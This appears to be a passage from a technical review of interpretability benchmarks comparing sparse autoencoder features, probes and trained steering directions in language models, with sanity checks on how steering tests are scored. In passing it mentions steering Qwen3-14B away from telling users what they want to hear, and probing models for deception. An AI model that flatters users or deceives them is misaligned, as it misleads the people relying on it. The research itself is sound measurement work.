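This is a fairly direct comparison of SAE features with neurons, and its result conflicts with MIB's. The two studies differ in where and how they intervene. MIB replaces whole feature values with values from another input, while the path study makes small changes to many features at once. SAEs might be better suited to small coordinated changes than to clean replacement. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of edit on the same SAE.

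### Can one method learn to do both?

ReFT-r1 is the clearest success in AxBench. It detects concepts about as well as a probe, and its steering score is more than five times as high. It steers nearly as well as prompting at the earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B (0.633 against 0.698), but falls well behind on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scores much higher than it does on the smaller model.

Training on the effect of an edit isn't enough to steer well. The supervised steering vector is trained only on its effect on the model's writing, yet it has the lowest steering score of all. The problem may be the vector's strength rather than its direction. Wu and colleagues let its length vary during training, then multiplied it by the same kind of steering factors as the others, so they may have tested it at a strength far from the one it was trained to work at.

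DAS also trains on interventions, and it had the best average in nearly every column of MIB. Across the 16 combinations, it beat the mask over neurons by an average of about 7 points, about the same as the neurons' lead over SAE features. Later entries scored higher. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report that a variant with a simple nonlinear step raised the Llama results on RAVEL from 58–75 percent to 70–84 percent. They warn that a flexible enough featurizer might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as an overly powerful probe can.

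All these methods need labels or worked examples for every concept. The sparse shift autoencoder is an attempt to get controllable features without them.

#### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues train on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between the two activations, the autoencoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = W_e(\boldsymbol{\delta} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e, \qquad \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} = W_d\,\hat{\mathbf{c}} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

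Here $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ is its estimate of how much each concept changed. Training minimises the reconstruction error subject to a limit on the average number of entries in $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ that aren't zero:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} - \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{c}} \rVert_0 \le \beta$$

In the proof, the limit $\beta$ is the average number of concepts that really change in a pair. Suppose a third of pairs change only tense, a third change only voice and a third change both, always by varying amounts. The true average is then 4/3. The mixed features $t + v$ and $t - v$ would reconstruct every pair just as well, but a limit of 4/3 rules them out because both change in practically every pair, for an average of 2.

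With the mixed features ruled out, each column of $W_d$ is a direction that changes exactly one concept in the activation. The proof doesn't cover how that change would affect later layers.

Practice also differs from the proof. Counting nonzero entries doesn't suit gradient-based training, so the researchers limit the sum of absolute values instead. They don't know how many concepts vary in real data, so they give $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ as many entries as the activation. The proof also assumes that the size of a change varies continuously, which doesn't fit a switch from English to French well.

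The new method had the highest correlational score in the case where the theory matters most, a small dataset with two correlated concepts. Its MCC on Gemma-2-2B was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs. On more natural data, its advantage was smaller or absent. For refusal, the new method scored 0.62, a published SAE scored 0.61, and the probe scored 0.90.

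The steering evidence is more limited. The main measure is the cosine similarity between a learned direction and the difference between two held-out activations that differ in one concept. This similarity was generally higher for methods with a higher MCC. A direction for switching from English to French, learned on words for occupations, also transferred to words for household objects. These tests only compare vectors and don't examine text generated by the model.

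In one test, Joshi and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts about stereotypically male jobs and added the direction most correlated with gender. Female pronouns became common at a lower steering strength than with a published SAE's direction. Counting pronouns shows that the direction works, but not whether it also changed the profession, the tone or anything else. Mueller, Lee and colleagues measured other concepts in their independent test, and the side effects of these autoencoders still outweighed the intended effects on average.

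When Joshi and colleagues made $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ longer than the number of varying concepts, MCC fell substantially but steering accuracy rose. Higher MCC therefore went with worse steering when they compared different lengths of $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ within the same method, although it went with better steering when they compared methods.

#### Does sparsity itself reduce side effects?

Sparse shift autoencoders differ from ordinary SAEs in their data, layer and training, so their results can't isolate the effect of sparsity. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* isolates it better by comparing a sparsity penalty with an L2 penalty, as described earlier. The sparse version drifted less in all three language models and for all three kinds of path. Its advantage was larger at the stronger of two penalty strengths, as we would expect if sparsity were the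 cause.

The drift measure leaves out the written text and uses distances inside each autoencoder's own feature space. The two spaces differ, so equal drift in both could correspond to unequal changes in the model.

#### A parallel in image models

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, found a similar split between detection and side effects in models that process images. For each concept, they find a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 and erase the concept from an image's representation $\mathbf{h}$:

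$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

They then apply this edit to images that do not contain the concept and check whether a classifier for some other property gets worse. Editing along a direction that represents only the concept should not affect that classifier's accuracy.

A linear support vector machine, a type of linear probe, separated the concepts best, and its directions for different concepts overlapped least. But those directions still caused collateral damage, often more than SAE-based directions did. This is one of the few results in which SAEs have fewer side effects than a supervised detector. However, the benchmark's SAE-based methods also use labels to select or combine features, so the result is evidence for using SAE features, not for doing without labels.

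### What labels buy, and what the feature space buys

The claim that supervised methods beat SAEs conflates several advantages. Researchers can use labels to pick an existing feature or to train a new direction, in which case the training objective also matters. The space the features come from may also be good or bad, regardless of how the labels are used.

Most of the detection gap between SAEs and the difference in means comes from how the SAE feature is chosen. In AxBench, the gap is 0.247 when the feature is matched to the concept by its automatic description. Choosing the feature with labels closes 90 percent of that gap. The SAE had usually learned a feature that tracked the concept, but matching by description picked the wrong one.

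For steering, the training objective appears to matter more than having labels. The probe, the difference in means and ReFT-r1 each learn one direction from the same labeled examples, but they score 0.098, 0.239 and 0.543 respectively. The probe scores lower than an SAE feature learned without labels.

Choosing SAE features with labels didn't improve steering in AxBench, but it seems to have done so in a later study. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags people give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B, they measured how often it fired in each post and looked for the tag it predicted best. Their matching score penalizes false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, one false alarm counts about as much as ten misses. They discarded features with little direct effect on the output,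 then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, scoring around 0.6, though still less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features, using the features' automatic descriptions, and got results close to the original low ones. The SAEs could therefore steer much better than AxBench suggested.

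It is less clear how much this strengthens the case for SAEs, because the procedure chooses the concepts along with the features and excludes any tag that no feature matches well. LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the original ones, which suggests that the new tags are easier. Prompting still outperformed SAE steering on the same tags, which is the fairest comparison, but the gap mostly closed on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears.

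The selective procedure may also explain why labels helped here and not in AxBench. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only excellent matches. Most of the benefit remained when they dropped the filter for effects on the output, so unusually precise detection may be a decent sign that a feature can control the output, even though merely good detection isn't.

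The evidence for the SAE feature space itself is mixed. In MIB, SAE features did worse than neurons when both used the same kind of label-trained mask. On the path task they did slightly better than raw activations, and in image models they often caused less damage than the best linear detector. DAS shows that there are better directions than neurons or current SAE features, since it reaches well over 90 percent on GPT-2's cities using only a rotation.

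### Finding concepts nobody labelled

All these benchmarks begin with a list of concepts. That favours methods that can learn from the list, and gives no credit for finding a concept that isn't on it. An SAE might produce a feature for a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe for deception requires someone to suspect deception and collect examples.

AxBench relies on SAEs for its concepts, which are descriptions of SAE features, even though supervised methods outperform SAEs on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require the concepts to be specified in advance, and suggest that the two approaches can complement each other. A researcher could use an SAE to find a concept, then collect examples of it and train ReFT-r1 or DAS to control it.

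That division of labour is sensible, but it assumes that SAEs find important unlabelled concepts more reliably than the alternatives, which the benchmarks don't test. Principal components and neurons also come without labels, and researchers could search them in the same way. Researchers could test the assumption directly by training a model to have an unusual behaviour and comparing how often other researchers, who haven't been told what it is, discover it with each set of features.

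## How far can steering-based tests themselves be trusted?

The case against correlational scores depends on interventional scores, which can also be wrong. Researchers can check interventional scores by applying them to features of known quality. An SAE with random directions should score badly, and a dictionary of the true features should score higher than any trained SAE. Some widely used interventional scores fail one of these checks.

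### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them at a time. They trained four types of SAE on the sums, each with the correct number of features, and compared every true direction with the most similar direction in each SAE.

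In the more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance. The Top-K SAE recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9 percent. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of activations rather than for each activation, recovered only 3 of 3,200 directions but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

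Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The "frozen decoder" version keeps the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trains only the encoder. The "frozen encoder" version uses random weights to determine which texts activate each feature, and trains only the decoder and thresholds. The "soft-frozen decoder" version lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

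These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing uses the single best feature for each concept, and the editing test is SAEBench's version of RAVEL.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
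| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 for the baselines against 0.72) and on editing (0.73 against 0.72). Both comparisons are accurate, but they use different versions of the baseline, and no single version matches the trained SAE on both tasks.

The editing scores should also be compared with the score of about 0.5 that an edit gets for doing nothing. The trained SAE gains 0.22 over that baseline. The frozen decoder gains about a quarter as much and the frozen encoder nearly two thirds as much. Only the soft-frozen decoder gains as much as the trained SAE, but training can change its random directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The best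 match among 73,728 purely random directions would typically be only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coinciding with a given true feature, but a direction can be useful for editing without coinciding with one. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

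Across all the tests on real activations, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the handicapped ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, but so little on these tests that a researcher who saw only an editing score of 0.64 or 0.73 couldn't tell whether the SAE had learned its features or started with most of them. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the test couldn't have distinguished anything, since even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51.

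### Why a random dictionary can pass an editing test

The SAEBench version of RAVEL uses a trained mask to swap a group of features together, and the group can be selective even if no single feature in it is.

Suppose one direction in the activation controls the answer for a city's country and a perpendicular one controls the answer for its language. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about ±0.02 with each. Swapping one random feature would therefore change both answers by similar, tiny amounts. But the SAEs in the table have about 160 active features per token, and the mask can select many of them at once. If it selects 100 features that all push the country answer in the right direction, their effects on it add up to 100 × 0.02 = 2. Their effects on the language answer have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. The whole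 edit therefore affects the country answer ten times as strongly as the language answer.

This probably partly explains why the frozen versions score above the floor. Korznikov and colleagues present a similar account, in which the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a rich random dictionary, but only as a hypothesis. Much of the score credited to the SAE comes from the labels used to train the mask. Testing the mask on new examples doesn't remove this problem, because the group produces a selective edit on those too.

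The steering test by Mueller and colleagues changes one feature at a time, so random features can't cancel each other's side effects in this way. This makes its low selectivity scores harder to dismiss, because an overly easy test could explain only high scores.

### Three checks on the SAEBench scores

Chanin's advice against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation rests on three checks:

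- Does the same SAE get the same score when only the random seed of the evaluation changes? Chanin ran each evaluation five times.
- Does the score rise as an SAE trains? Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points along the way.
- Does the score agree with the truth? Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones.

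The number after each score's name is how many features the test deletes. The first column of results gives the standard deviation between runs as a share of the mean.

| Score | Variation between runs | As the SAE trains | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | Rises | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.2% | Rises | Not testable |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 | 4.4% | Falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
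| Spurious correlation removal, 500 | 6.2% | Falls for all four | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 | 39% | Rises | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 | 2.8% | Falls for all four | 0.60 |

Neither of the deletion scores passes every check at any setting in the table. A falling score during training might not discredit the test by itself, since Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can improve at reconstruction without finding the true features. The stronger evidence comes from the artificial activations, for which Chanin built a perfect dictionary from 4,096 of the true directions. With ten deletions, this dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal.

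This may be because the test deletes a fixed number of features. If the unwanted concept occupies one feature of the perfect dictionary, deleting the ten features most associated with it also removes nine others, and the classifier may depend on some of those. A worse SAE might spread the concept over all ten, so that each deletion helps remove it. This would also explain why the correlation with the truth turns negative when the test deletes hundreds of features.

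Sparse probing, a correlational score, best tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true features, but it was better at ranking the SAEs than at showing how far they were from the truth. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE identified single true features with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged only from 0.56 to 0.79.

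RAVEL's overall score was among the most repeatable, but Chanin couldn't compare it with the ground truth, because computing it requires a real language model that answers questions about cities. Repeatability doesn't make a score valid, and the soft-frozen SAEs matched the trained ones on this score. Its two components were much less stable than their average. The cause score varied by 2.8 percent between runs and the isolation score by 2.5 percent, so a run that changed the target more often must usually have disturbed the other attributes more often too. The two components are worth examining separately, but this variation makes that harder.

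Correlational scores are still not better, because they can miss faults that interventional tests detect. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a published SAE, so that each feature still responded to the same texts but had another feature's direction. Steering with those features would change the wrong things. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because sparse probing uses only the encoder. RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and both deletion scores fell to about zero.

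Neither kind of score is reliably better than the other. The two scores that did worst are the ones that use only a probe's output on the edited activation, so their failures are not direct evidence against tests that measure what the later layers do.

### What counts as the same strength?

A stronger edit usually has larger effects, both intended and unintended. Comparing two methods fairly therefore requires making their edits equally strong, and there is more than one way to do that.

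In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the SAE's decoder and a group of grammatical features fixed, and changed only how they calculated the features' values. One set of values came from the SAE's own encoder, and the other from a refit, which adjusts the active features to reconstruct the activation at least as well as the encoder's values do. For pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, they replaced the group's values in one sentence with those from the other and measured how far the model's preference moved between "is" and "are".

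They then rescaled the refit's edit to be as strong as the encoder's, either by giving both the same length or by making both change the model's next-token probabilities by the same total amount. The standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows:

| What the two edits had in common | Average difference in effect (logits) | Answer switches lost, out of 175 |
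|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.181 | 11 |
| Change in next-token probabilities | 0.021 | 0 |

A difference of 0.181 is small compared with the typical effect of the encoder's edit, which was above 3 logits in earlier tests on the same model. But it matters when the model is close to switching its answer, and many benchmarks count only whether the answer changes.

The effects of equal-length edits can also differ much more. Zhang and colleagues constructed feature values that reconstructed the activation as well as the encoder's did. The resulting edits had the same length as the encoder's at every token but a somewhat different direction. On 478 inputs to Gemma-2-9B, the effects of the two edits differed by 0.75 logits on average, and in 77 cases only one of the two edits switched the answer. After the edits were rescaled to equal KL divergence, the average difference fell to 0.03 logits and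 the number of such cases fell to 8.

Matching the effect on the output isn't always better. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token brought the two edits closest together. Choosing a strength based on the model's output on the same input that the test will score is also somewhat circular. When Zhang and colleagues instead used other sentences to choose one strength for all inputs, the average difference on Gemma-2-9B fell only from 0.88 to 0.70. Agreement with the encoder also doesn't show that either edit is right.

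The problem applies to earlier comparisons too. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its own maximum, which can change the activations much more for one type of SAE than for another. Some of the differences in selectivity between types of SAE may therefore come from differences in steering strength.

A less circular approach is to measure the disturbance on unrelated text. In *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), every direction gets whatever strength produces the same KL divergence on a set of neutral prompts. For a small edit that adds $c$ times a direction $\mathbf{v}$, this divergence is approximately

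$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Two directions of equal length can have very different values of $\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}$, so edits of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts.

Luo and colleagues used this method to test a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to tell users what they want to hear. The direction moved the model's preference by 4.2 logits. None of 320 random directions moved it as far, but one in twenty moved it by at least 2.3 logits, more than half as much. A random direction is therefore a useful baseline, even though it is nearly orthogonal to the direction being tested.

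Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter control, which recomputes the direction after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within each pair. Four of these 320 control directions beat the real one, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Random swapping often leaves much of the original direction in place, and a quarter of the control directions had a similarity above 0.5. A method that fails to beat this control may therefore still have found the right concept. They recommend reporting how similar the control directions are to the real one.

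### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can also produce the right output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers swap the part of an activation that lies along one direction.

A small network could store a quantity $x$ in an activation $h = (x, 0, x)$. If its later layers compute the output as $2h_2 + h_3$, the output is always $x$, and only the third number carries $x$ to the output. The first number also equals $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for every input, though changing it would change the output.

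Now suppose a researcher swaps along the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input with $x = 1$ into an input with $x = 0$. The two activations differ by (1, 0, 1), and the swap transfers only the part of this difference that lies along $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot(1,0,1)\big)\,\mathbf{v} = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as if $x$ had changed. But the third number, which the model really uses, is still 0. The swap used the first number to detect $x$ and the second to control the output, and only the edit connects them.

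A method that searches for directions by their effect on the output can easily find a direction like this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on a task in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people receives something. DAS found a direction inside an MLP, and swapping the activation along that direction lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 47 percent. Swapping the MLP's entire activation had almost no effect, and earlier research had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Makelov and colleagues argue that the outputs of whole layers, which most of the tests of SAEs and probes edit, are less prone to the illusion.

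Wu and colleagues disputed in 2024 that such effects are an illusion, arguing that they can reveal real structure in the model that happens to be inactive on the inputs tested. Whether a pathway is normally active may not matter for steering, since a dormant pathway can still control the output, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a feature is how the model represents a concept.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of swapping the whole activation at the same place. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so its effect must come from the model. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

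In six small models, swapping activations only along the direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At one verb in a film review, swapping the whole activation had 9 percent of the effect of changing the entire input, while swapping along the DAS direction had 86 percent. This excess came largely from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

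The comparison measures only the size of the effect, so it can miss a misleading direction. In the three-number example, the whole swap and the misleading direction both change the output by exactly 1. The comparison also doesn't work for RAVEL, where swapping the whole activation changes every attribute of the city at once. DAS's lead on that task therefore needs a different explanation, but on tasks scored only on whether the answer changes, part of its lead could be this kind of excess.

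Features chosen by correlation are less exposed to the problem because nobody selected them for their effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the difference in averages stayed close to the whole swap on most tasks. Steering far above a feature's normal range could still accidentally activate a dormant pathway.

### Controls for a steering test

These failures suggest a set of controls, most of which cost little compared with training an SAE:

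- Run the entire procedure on random features, including any search or trained mask, and report the score of an edit that does nothing. The same baseline can expose a bad score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for images with an untrained SAE and with random activations, and one of the scores it tested barely distinguished the three.
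- Steer at several strengths and plot the side effects against the intended effect. Two methods are then comparable wherever their intended effects are equal, even if their units of strength are not. If some inputs never reach the required strength, report how many, since they tend to be the ones on which the methods differ most.
- Measure off-target effects on many concepts, and use the same list for every method. The KL divergence on neutral text is a useful addition because it can reveal a change in something that isn't on the list, although it can't identify what changed.
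- Examine what the model writes as well as what a probe reads, since a probe can mix concepts that the model keeps apart. Automatic judges need checking too. Luo and colleagues compared theirs with human ratings and got an F1 score of only 0.56, so they treated its results as merely descriptive.
- For any direction trained on its effects, swap the whole activation at the same place. If that has no effect, the direction shows what the model can be made to do, not how it normally works.
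- Repeat both the training and the evaluation with different seeds. Chanin trained four slightly different SAEs with three seeds each, and on several scores, including targeted probe perturbation with ten deletions, each seed produced a different winner. When five repeat evaluations have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores should differ by about $3.9s$ before anyone concludes that one SAE is better. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deletions, that is a difference of 0.083, on a score that averages only 0.094.
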